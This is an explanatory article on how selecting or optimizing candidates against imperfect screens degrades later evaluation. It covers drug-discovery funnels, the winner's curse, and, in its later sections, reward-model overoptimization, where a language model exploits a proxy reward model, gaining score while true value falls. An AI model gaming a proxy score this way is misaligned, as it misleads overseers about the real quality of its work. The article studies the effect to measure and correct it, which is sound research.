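# How optimizing proposals against imperfect screens degrades downstream evaluation

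## What screens and later tests are meant to do

People who look for something rare among many possibilities usually test in stages. A drug company cannot give a million chemicals to patients, so its chemists first run a cheap laboratory test on all of them and send only the best scorers to slower, more expensive tests. AI systems that propose molecules, training methods or research ideas face the same constraint because they can produce proposals much faster than anyone can check them thoroughly.

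A *candidate*, or proposal, is an item put forward for testing. A *screen* is a cheap early test that decides which candidates go on to a *later test*, or downstream evaluation, which is slower and more expensive. X is a candidate's score on the screen, Y is its score on the later test, and V is its true value, meaning how good it would be in its intended use. Nobody can observe V during screening, and X tracks it only loosely. Staged testing tolerates this because later tests can catch the screen's mistakes. It is less clear whether they still do when someone has picked the candidates for their high X, or an AI system has built them to score high on X. Drug development has used staged testing for decades, and its stages illustrate these terms.

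### The stages of a drug pipeline

The search usually begins with a library, a collection of molecules that might act on some protein involved in a disease. Its maximum size depends on the screening method. Traditional laboratory screening reaches about 2 million compounds, according to *vScreenML v2.0*, a paper on screening by computer. Libraries in which every molecule carries a DNA barcode can hold a billion. The supplier Enamine offers about 29 billion molecules made to order, far more than any laboratory could test one by one.

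A laboratory assay then tests whether a molecule affects the target in a dish. *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction* describes a typical case. The researchers wanted molecules that keep two proteins in breast cancer cells from binding to each other. They tested about 78,500 and kept 439 that gave a strong enough signal and had no suspect chemical features. Repeating the assay at more doses confirmed 198 of the 439. The researchers then ran two counter-screens to identify molecules that only appear to work because they interfere with the assay's own chemistry.

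The next step is nonclinical (or preclinical) research, traditionally animal studies that test whether the molecule is toxic and whether it helps in an animal version of the disease. In September 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations, to make clear that human cells, organs-on-chips and computer models can also supply safety evidence where appropriate. The rule does not abolish animal studies. Once the company has the nonclinical data, it applies for permission to test in people, and the FDA has 30 days to review the application.

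The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes three phases of trials. Phase I gives the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to find out how much the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. Phase II enrols up to several hundred patients for as long as two years to study side effects and look for early signs of efficacy, but it is too small to settle whether the drug helps. Phase III is meant to settle that, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It also supplies most of the safety data, because smaller trials can miss rarer side effects. The standard in phase III is often harder too, as *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* describes the phase as a comparison with the treatments already available. The regulator then examines the whole record and approves or refuses the drug.

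Costs generally rise as a drug candidate moves through testing, though not at every step. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated average spending per candidate, in 2018 dollars, at $11.8 million for the nonclinical stage, $7.1 million for phase I, $21.0 million for phase II and $89.3 million for phase III. The regulator's review adds only $2.6 million. The cost per patient falls from about $81,000 in phase I to $53,000 in phase III, but the average number of patients per trial rises from 51 in phase I to 235 in phase II and 630 in phase III. Later trials need more people because a modest benefit or an uncommon side effect may take hundreds or thousands of patients to detect, while a badly tolerated dose can show up in a few dozen volunteers.

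Much of the cost of developing drugs comes from those that fail. In the same estimates, an approved drug costs $172.7 million on average counting only the spending on that drug, and $515.8 million including the spending on drugs that failed. Even a crude screen therefore saves a great deal of money if it stops a bad molecule before phase III.

AI research agents, programs that plan and run experiments on their own, use a similar funnel. The agent in *The Little Scientist* (2026) writes new algorithms and runs them through a quick "smoke test", the lighter tier of a two-tier evaluation that lets it try many ideas. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) proposes that autonomous runs "cheaply screen many directions" and human researchers then help turn the most promising into verified results.

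### The reassuring argument

An imperfect screen looks harmless if the later tests are good, because they will throw out the bad candidates it lets through, and the only loss is the time and money spent testing them. Laboratory screening routinely relies on this. *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import* reports a project in which chemists tested 25,608 molecules and got 409 hits. They expected many of the hits to be wrong, since false positives "often dominate initial hit lists", so they tested all 409 again.

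A bolder version of this argument appears in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In the study it describes, copies of the company's AI model Claude searched for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Anthropic suggests that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate" for any lack of "research taste", a feel for which ideas will work, in current models. Agents that can run many cheap experiments could find by brute force what a person with good taste would have guessed. The bottleneck would then move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. On this view, a weak filter at the start matters little if the later tests are sound.

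The argument that later tests will correct a screen's mistakes applies only to bad candidates that pass. If a screen rejects a good candidate, that candidate never reaches a later test. Even for bad candidates, the argument holds only if the later tests remove enough of them, and checking this requires a few definitions.

### Rates, base rates and predictive validity

Suppose that a test passes every candidate whose score reaches some threshold, and that a candidate counts as good if its true value V reaches some standard. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good candidates that the test lets through. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that it lets through. The *base rate*, b, is the share of good candidates among those entering the test, and the *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of good candidates among those that passed. The four fit together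 as follows:

PPV = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of hits that are false, which equals 1 − PPV, and some of the literature uses the same name for both. *Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery* lists "false positive" percentages from 11% to 91% for past screening campaigns, and these are shares of hits. In the worst campaign, chemists screened 214,071 compounds, and 91% of the 1,262 hits failed on confirmation. If there were no other hits, the assay wrongly passed about 1,150 of more than 200,000 inactive compounds, a false positive rate of roughly 0.5%. The assay rejected more than 99% of the inactive compounds, but about nine-tenths of its hits were still false because active compounds were so scarce.

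A test's positive predictive value (PPV) is weak evidence of how good the test is, because the same test will have a higher PPV when given better candidates. Cooper, Saracci and Cole (1979) warned in *Describing the validity of carcinogen screening tests* that predictive value is a popular but poorly suited measure of a screening test's usefulness.

*Predictive validity* describes how well a test ranks candidates, whatever the threshold. It is the correlation between the test's scores and the candidates' true values. It equals 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), which models the whole drug pipeline with decision theory, distinguishes predictive validity from reliability, the consistency of a test's results when it is repeated. A reliable test can still give the same wrong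 answer every time. If scores are assumed to follow a particular distribution, such as a normal one, predictive validity and the threshold together determine the true and false positive rates.

It is hard to measure how well a screen predicts results in patients. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues point out in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that the candidates a screen rejects never reach the clinic, so nobody learns how they would have done there. Companies instead judge each stage by the next one, which the paper calls an "imperfect" reference because only the last decision in the chain goes to the regulator. A laboratory assay that agrees well with animal studies will look successful for years, even if neither has much to do with what happens in patients.

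### The odds rule

The effect of several tests in a row is easiest to follow in odds. Let A be the number of good candidates at the start and U the number of bad ones, so that the odds of good to bad are A/U. A test passes TPR × A of the good ones and FPR × U of the bad ones. It follows that

odds after the test = odds before it × (TPR / FPR)

and, for a screen X followed by a later test Y,

final odds = (A / U) × (TPR of X / FPR of X) × (TPR of Y / FPR of Y).

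A test multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by the ratio of the rate at which it passes good candidates to the rate at which it passes bad ones. Only this ratio, not the individual rates, determines how much the test improves the quality of the survivors. A test that passes 80% of good candidates and 40% of bad ones doubles the odds, while one that passes 80% and 5% multiplies them by 16. A test that passes good and bad candidates equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however many candidates it rejects. Each further stage multiplies the odds by its own ratio, and dividing the final odds by one plus the odds gives the share of survivors that are good.

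The FDA's old standard for approving drugs used this multiplication. From the 1960s the agency typically asked for two successful trials, and Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* explains that this was meant to protect against a single trial succeeding by chance. If a useless drug has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each trial, it has a 1 in 400 chance of passing both, provided the results are independent.

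The rates of the later test must be the ones that hold *among candidates that have already passed the screen*. The TPR of Y in the formula is the chance that Y passes a candidate, given that the candidate is good and that X passed it; the FPR of Y is the same chance for a bad candidate that X passed. A laboratory that measures its later test on ordinary candidates may get rates that are wrong for the survivors. For example, a later test that exactly repeated the screen, errors included, would pass every survivor, good or bad, so its ratio of TPR to FPR would be 1, even if that ratio was 16 among ordinary candidates.

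The two sets of rates are the same when the tests have independent errors. This means that bad candidates that passed the screen are no more likely than other bad candidates to pass the later test, and the same holds among good candidates. The scores X and Y can still correlate across all candidates, and normally will, because both depend on V.

This condition matters for current policy. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as senior FDA officials, announced that one main trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough, instead of two trials. That evidence can include a second trial, data from related drugs, or data from animal models. A second trial can add a new factor to the formula, but animal results may not. If a company took the drug into trials because its animal results were good, those results were bound to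 be good whether or not the drug works in people, and they are already included in the odds rule.

### A base case with independent errors

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidates are good. A screen and a later test each pass 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

| | Good | Bad | Odds of good to bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 100 | 9,900 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
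| After the screen | 80 | 495 | 16 to 99 | about 14% |
| After the later test | 64 | about 25 | 256 to 99 | about 72% |

The 1% is realistic for early drug research. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts the chance of eventual approval below about 1% for products in preclinical research and below about 10% for those entering clinical trials. The 80% and the 5% are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

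The reassuring argument works in this case. Six out of seven candidates that pass the screen are bad, but after one more test of the same quality, nearly three out of four of those remaining are good. A third such test would raise the share of good candidates to about 98%. The screen also reduces the number of candidates the later test must evaluate from 10,000 to 575. However, the two tests together reject 36 of the 100 good candidates, and nobody re-examines them.

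All of this depends on the two factors of 16 and on the later test working as well on its 575 candidates as it did when researchers measured its rates. Bad candidates may pass the screen more than 5% of the time, for instance because whoever proposed them was aiming for a high score. The later test may misjudge the same candidates as the screen, for the same reasons. It may also become less accurate, either because there are too many candidates to examine properly or because researchers reuse it until the candidates fit that test as well.

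## What choosing the top scorers on an imperfect screen yields

The base case assumed the screen's rates of 80% and 5%. A simple statistical model derives such rates from the screen's predictive validity and its threshold. The model assumes a fixed pool of candidates that nobody has shaped to score well, such as a chemical library that existed before anyone chose the screen.

### The expected value of a top scorer

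To put X and V on comparable scales, subtract from each its average over the pool and divide by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. An average candidate then has a score of 0 and a value of 0, and a candidate with X = 2 lies two standard deviations above average on the screen. Suppose also that X and V are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve and that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud around a straight line. Their correlation r is the screen's predictive validity. Under these assumptions

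V = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z is a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of X. Z stands for everything about true value that the screen misses. Since Z averages 0 whatever the score,

expected V, given that X = x, is r × x.

At r = 0.5, a candidate who scores four standard deviations above average on the screen is expected to be only two above average in value. Individual candidates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.87, compared with 1 in the unselected pool.

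The top score rises slowly as the pool grows. The best of 100 independent candidates scores about 2.5 on average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Multiplying the top score by r gives that candidate's expected value.

| Candidates screened | Expected top score | Winner's expected value at r = 0.5 | Winner's expected value at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
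| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 candidates and improves its screen from r = 0.5 to r = 0.6. The winner's expected value rises from 1.93 to 2.31. With the old screen, the laboratory would have needed about 300,000 candidates to get the same result. Larger pools must grow by a larger factor to match the same improvement in r. A pool of 100 would have to grow to about 460, and a pool of a million to roughly 200 million. The tails of a bell curve thin out so fast that each tenfold increase in candidates adds less to the top score than the one before, whereas r multiplies the whole score.

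The base case assumed a good screen. In the model, if 1% of candidates are good, a screen needs a predictive validity (r) of about 0.8 to pass 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad. If a screen with r = 0.6 also passed 575 of the 10,000 candidates, only about half of the 100 good ones would be among them. At r = 0.5, just under 40 would be.

### The winner's curse

In every row of the table, the winner's score is higher than its expected true value. At r = 0.5, the top scorer out of 10,000 scores 3.9 but has an expected true value of 1.9. A candidate usually needs both real merit and a lucky scoring error to come first out of 10,000, and the error does not raise its true value.

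*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decisions in general. In its simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that alternative and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Petroleum engineers had described a similar problem in competitive bidding by 1971, and the name *winner's curse* has spread from auctions to all kinds of selection.

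The curse is worst when the alternatives are equally good, because errors alone then determine which one ranks first. If the three true values are further apart, the best alternative can rank first because it is better. In a published correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a simulation error had made their original disappointment figures for this case too small. With true values one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published, and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.07, though the analyst picks the best alternative 98% of the time.

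A winner can fall short of its estimate even when no better option was available. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, distinguishes this shortfall from regret, which is the value lost by not picking the best option. In the three-way tie, the analyst overestimates the winner by 0.85 but has no regret, because the other options were equally good. Inflated scores can therefore be acceptable in a screen that only decides which candidates go forward. They become a problem when someone reads the score as a forecast, for example to decide whether the winner justifies an expensive trial or beats a product whose value is already well established.

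Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* sets out the procedure. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, a distribution of how good such candidates tend to be. Bayes' rule combines the prior with each estimate to give a posterior, an updated distribution for that candidate's true value. The analyst then ranks the candidates by the averages of their posteriors. Suppose the prior is normal with average μ and variance s², and that a candidate's estimate m has an error variance of e². Its adjusted estimate is

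μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (m − μ).

The fraction in square brackets is the *reliability* of the estimate. It equals r² because m and V are in the same units here. The earlier formula has r instead because standardizing had already reduced the scores' wider spread.

If all candidates share one prior and one error variance, every estimate shrinks towards the average by the same fraction, so the correction lowers expectations for the winner but doesn't change which candidate wins. The order can change when some tests are noisier than others. For example, if the prior has average 0 and variance 1, a candidate with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, and falls behind one with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25, which shrinks only to 1.6.

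An analyst who chooses by adjusted estimates will not be disappointed on average. Each adjusted estimate is already the average true value of candidates with that evidence, so picking the highest adds no further bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this fails if the prior is wrong. For example, an analyst who overrates the pool will still be disappointed. Smith and Winkler therefore also considered a hierarchical prior, which treats the candidates as draws from a common distribution and uses their estimates to learn about it. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, add a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, so their method can shrink some estimates proportionally more than others. In simulations and on real experiments at Meta, it removed more of the bias than existing methods did.

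The theory also predicts the size of the curse for candidates that an AI system writes. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and compared scores on small test sets with accuracy on held-out questions. The normal model predicts that the winner's true advantage over the average of its round equals its measured advantage times the reliability. With 16 test questions, the true advantage was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the language model and the task. Across test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model's predictions of this ratio were off by 0.064 on average. Hu and Tang also estimated the reliability from a run's own records and shrank the winners' measured advantages accordingly. With 16 questions, this cut the average overstatement from 5 percentage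 points to within 0.6, although the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

A candidate can beat the others in its round without improving on the current version. Suppose a single rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the test's error. It still has about a 16% chance of scoring better. When it does, its measured gain averages about half a standard deviation, so a rule that keeps whatever scores better will record a modest improvement when the true change is a loss about twice that size. The scores of bad proposals that pass a threshold therefore overstate their value by more than the unfiltered comparison of candidates suggests.

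### Accuracy against numbers

A drug company usually cares less about a candidate's expected value than about the chance that it is good enough to be a medicine. Scannell and Bosley build their single-step model around that chance. Like the model above, it assumes that score and true value are jointly normal. If t is the score needed to pass and v the value needed to count as good, the positive predictive value is

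PPV = P(X ≥ t and V ≥ v) / P(X ≥ t).

A score threshold of 2.32 standard deviations passes the top hundredth of candidates, so a company must screen about 100 to get one through. Raising the threshold to 3.09 passes only the top thousandth and requires screening about 1,000. Scannell and Bosley therefore use a single quantity for both the strictness of the screen and its throughput, the number of candidates it can handle. They vary throughput up to 10 million and predictive validity from 0 to 0.98, at base rates of 1% and 1 in 100,000. The model is meant for early research, where few candidates pass and few are good, and it would give different results for late clinical trials.

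Working the formula for a base rate of 1% gives these positive predictive values:

| Candidates screened per pass | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 57% | 79% |

Scannell and Bosley's main result is that, over much of the range, an extra 0.1 of correlation raises the PPV more than a tenfold increase in throughput does. In the middle row, going from r = 0.5 to r = 0.6 raises the PPV from 34% to 52%, while screening ten times as many candidates at r = 0.5 raises it only to 46%. At 100 candidates per pass, however, the tenfold increase helps more, giving a PPV of 23% against 19% for the extra correlation. This is because making a screen stricter raises the PPV more when the screen is loose than when it is already very strict.

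In the column for r = 0.1, where predictive validity is very low, screening 10,000 times as many candidates raises the PPV from about 2% to about 3%. Scannell and Bosley conclude that there is little point in paying for more throughput on a poor screen, and that a company should improve the screen's validity first. Throughput helps most when the screen is already accurate and good candidates are extremely scarce.

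When only 1 in 100,000 candidates is good, even strict screening leaves mostly bad ones. Among candidates scoring in the top ten-thousandth, about 0.4% are good at r = 0.5 and about 1% at r = 0.6.

For a base rate between the two, 1 in 1,000, Scannell and colleagues calculate that raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 at a throughput of 10,000 doubles the PPV from 5% to 10%. A company that kept r at 0.4 would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates to reach 10%. They also calculate that the top scorer among 200 candidates at r = 0.8 is more likely to work in people than the top scorer among 10 million at r = 0.2. Its expected value is also higher, at about 2.2 compared with 1.1.

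Accuracy is hard to manage because a change of 0.1 in r is hard to notice. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would take it for experimental noise, and Scannell and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of samples to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Throughput, however, is easy to count and report. Scannell and Bosley suspect this imbalance contributed to the long fall in drug productivity.

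A laboratory can raise r somewhat by repeating the screen and averaging the results. If a noisy screen has reliability ρ and would have predictive validity r₀ without noise, its actual predictive validity is r = r₀ × √ρ. For example, a screen with r₀ = 0.6 and a reliability of 0.5 has r = 0.42. Repeating it many times brings r close to 0.6 but not above it, because averaging cannot remove the errors that come from what the screen measures. Scannell and Bosley's predictive validity corresponds to r₀, whereas Scannell and colleagues use r, because a company deciding whether to believe a result faces both kinds of error.

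Real scores and values may not follow bell curves. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and got "sometimes identical, often similar, but sometimes predictably different results". Scannell and colleagues add that the advantage of quality over quantity held across a wide range of distributions. The results are stable partly because the PPV depends only on how candidates rank. If chemists replaced every score with its logarithm and adjusted the threshold to match, the same candidates would pass.

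The results can change more when the screen is less accurate among the top scorers than in the pool as a whole, since r is an average over all candidates and selection only uses the top. Hu and Tang found something similar in their prompt experiments, where the normal model overstated reliability when a few extreme effects dominated. Replacing the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects cut the model's average error from 0.064 to 0.034. Some rewrites were catastrophically bad, and they probably caused the overstatement by widening the spread of true values, which made the test look more discriminating even though these rewrites had no chance of ranking first. Heavy-tailed errors in the screen itself, where huge mistakes are more common than under a bell curve, can do more damage, because the highest scores may then be mostly error.

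### Near-duplicate candidates

The expected top scores of 2.5, 3.9 and 4.9 assume that the candidates are independent of each other. Many pools consist of families instead, such as small variations on one molecule or paraphrases of one prompt. Suppose that the scores of any two candidates in a pool have correlation c. Each score is then the sum of a part common to the whole pool and a part of the candidate's own. Choosing among the candidates can exploit only the second part, so

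expected top score = √(1 − c) × expected top score of as many independent candidates.

At c = 0.9, the best of 100 candidates scores 0.79 on average, slightly less than the best of three independent ones. The best of 10,000 scores 1.22, about as much as the best of five or six. A pool's *effective number* of candidates is the number of independent draws whose best would have the same average score. In this example, making the pool a hundred times larger roughly doubles its effective number.

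In the extreme case where candidates are identical, there is nothing to select. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026), which derives upper limits for the winner's curse, excludes a set of 60 competition mathematics problems for this reason. Four of the eight candidates failed every problem, so their results were identical.

Pools of prompts come close to this extreme. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint from August, covers three text-classification tasks and two small language models. It records which questions the models answered correctly with each prompt and uses these records to replay the selection of a winner many times. Under two different methods of estimating the effective number, selecting from a pool of 105 to 111 prompts was like selecting from about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws.

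The preprint also compares prompts by origin. Prompts generated by a language model were the least diverse, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Their effective number was only 2% to 4% of their actual number, against 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Group sizes could account for part of the difference, because a group's effective number cannot be less than one. A group of ten cannot have a ratio below 10%, even if all its members are copies, and the lowest ratio for generated prompts, 1.7%, is possible only in a group of at least 59. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about language models as a source of ideas than the whole pool's low effective number is about the value of trying many prompts.

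The winner's curse persists even when the prompts are similar. With 100 prompts and 100 test questions, the winner's score on one task exceeded its true accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of questions. A correction that treated every prompt as an independent draw subtracted far too much and was less accurate than making no correction. Corrections based on the effective number of independent prompts did much better.

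How much duplicates inflate the winner's score depends on whether they share the same errors. If a hundred prompts are tested on the same questions and produce nearly the same mistakes, both their true values and their errors are alike, so the winner is neither much better nor much luckier than the rest. But if a chemist tests a hundred nearly identical molecules in separate wells, each with its own measurement error, their true values hardly differ while their errors do. This is Smith and Winkler's three-way tie on a larger scale. The top score will look impressive, but almost all of its lead will come from measurement error.

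Duplication also affects how to divide a fixed number of test runs between trying more prompts and asking more questions per prompt. Where accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best split in the preprint put almost all the runs into more questions, which make the screen more accurate. On a task with room for improvement, trying more prompts continued to help even though the effective number of prompts stayed in the low single digits. A few more independent draws can be valuable when the pool still contains a prompt much better than the current winner.

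### Why harder selection still pays in this model

In the normal model, raising the threshold always increases the average value of the candidates that pass, as long as r is above zero, because that average is r times their average score. Selecting more strictly also widens the gap between score and value. At r = 0.5, the winner's score exceeds its value by 1.25 in a pool of 100 and by 2.43 in a pool of a million. The winner's value also nearly doubles over that range, so a laboratory still does better with the larger pool.

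These values are relative to the pool's average. If most of the pool is useless, the winner can be far above average and still not good enough to use. Screening more candidates would still bring the winner closer to usable, though perhaps slowly. In the model, true value cannot fall as the score rises, because the pool is fixed and r is the same at every score. A chemist or an AI system that uses the screen's results to design the next candidates changes the pool, so the correlation measured on the old pool may not hold for the new one.

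## What changes when candidates are made to pass the screen

A generator, meaning a person or program that produces new candidates, can use a screen's scores to keep the features that high scorers share and drop the others. After a few rounds, most of the pool has those features. Some of them make candidates better, and some only raise their scores.

In the base case, the screen and the later test each passed 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. Suppose a generator has learned what the screen rewards, so that half of its bad candidates now pass the screen, while everything else stays the same.

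| | Good | Bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the screen | 80 | 4,950 | 1.6% |
| After the later test | 64 | about 248 | 20.5% |

The final share of good candidates falls from 72% to about 20%. The screen now multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 1.6 instead of 16. It also sends 5,030 candidates to the later test instead of 575, so the laboratory pays for almost nine times as many tests.

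A generator may also learn to make more good candidates, since the screen rewards some real merit. It would have to raise the base rate from 1% to about 9% to bring the final share back to 72%. Optimizing against the screen increases the final share only if it raises the pool's odds of good to bad candidates by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio of the screen's true positive rate to its false positive rate. The example also assumes that the later test works as well as before.

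### Rare large errors

Choosing from a fixed pool can also go wrong, because a very large pool contains rare candidates that score far too high on the screen. Suppose V follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the screen's score equals V, except that one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score.

| Candidates screened | Winner's expected value without the flaw | Winner's expected value with the flaw |
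|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.50 |

A pool of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no flawed candidate, but a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A flawed candidate will almost certainly come first, although its value is 0 on average. The winner's expected value is lowest, at about 0.9, with around 2,500 candidates. Larger pools contain several flawed candidates, and the winner is the best of them. With a million candidates, the winner is the best of about 1,000 flawed ones, with an expected value of 3.2 instead of 4.9.

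If a generator learns to produce the flaw more often, the damage depends on how the laboratory uses the scores, for example whether it passes every candidate that scores above 3 or only the top scorer out of 10,000.

| Share of candidates with the flaw | Average value of candidates scoring above 3 | Expected value of the top scorer out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 3.85 |
| 0.1% | 1.89 | 1.50 |
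| 1% | 0.39 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| All | 0.00 | 3.85 |

A fixed pass mark becomes almost useless once a tenth of the candidates have the flaw. The ranking recovers when all of them have it, because a bonus that every candidate gets doesn't change their order. A laboratory that noticed the change could raise its pass mark by 10 points. This works only because every flaw adds the same amount. A generator that gave some candidates larger flaws than others would spoil the ranking as well.

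Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors that have no upper limit. They treat the score as true value plus an error, and call the error *heavy-tailed* if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, the chance of an error above t might fall as 1/t³, with the error independent of true value. A candidate can then score 10 with an error of 10 and an average true value, or with an error of 7 and a true value of 3. Errors above 7 are only about three times as common as errors above 10, but just one candidate in 740 has a true value above 3. Most candidates that score 10 therefore do so because of the error alone. If the error followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, errors above 7 would be more than a hundred billion times as common as errors above 10, and top scorers would usually have both a high true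 value and a large error.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the candidates that pass falls back toward the average of the whole pool as the pass mark keeps rising. Extreme scores then carry almost no information about value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the independent error instead has a tail thinner than any exponential, the average value of the candidates that pass keeps rising as long as better candidates exist.

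Developers of language models often try to prevent exploitation by limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point. They measure this distance by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. The same paper shows that this limit can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score arbitrarily high by giving slightly more probability to a few outputs with enormous scores, while the divergence stays close to zero and true value does not improve.

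Kwa and colleagues tested whether real screens have such errors by examining two reward models, which are programs that learn to score a language model's answers the way people would. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The results suggest light-tailed errors, though nobody can search all possible texts for extreme scores.

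Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a screen that scores very good and very bad candidates exactly but makes normal errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on candidates within one standard deviation of average. Sufficiently high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre candidates, because errors that large are more common than candidates that are truly that good. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both value and error are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues' example has light tails too, so this result presumably holds only for some kinds of dependence. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which pushing the score higher lowers true value.

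### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true value changes as an AI system raises a score. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Its "gold" score corresponds to V. They used this model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which they used as the screen.

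They raised the small model's score by two methods. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, training alters the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

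reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, d is about 2.4 when choosing among 1,000 answers and about 3.2 when choosing among 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

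Stricter selection could not lower true value in the normal model of a fixed pool, but it did in these experiments, even under best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged and only selects among its answers. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two scores to the winner's curse, which cannot by itself make true value fall. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra words have stopped helping.

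Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score took longer to fall. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization and overoptimized about as much as a smaller one. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits those methods as well, so they overoptimize even without an explicit screen.

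### What newer experiments have changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the language model may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

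The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of 2M draws. The best of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Moving further from the original model than the data supports adds nothing and risks overoptimization, so K should grow in line with log M. For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, the number of answers to choose from should grow no faster than roughly in proportion to M.

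Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the comparisons contained no random errors, their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain that each reward model achieved. A formula with log M instead of its square root did almost as well for the smallest reward model. Under either formula, data has strongly diminishing returns. Over the 500-fold range of M tested, √(log M) increases by only 40%.

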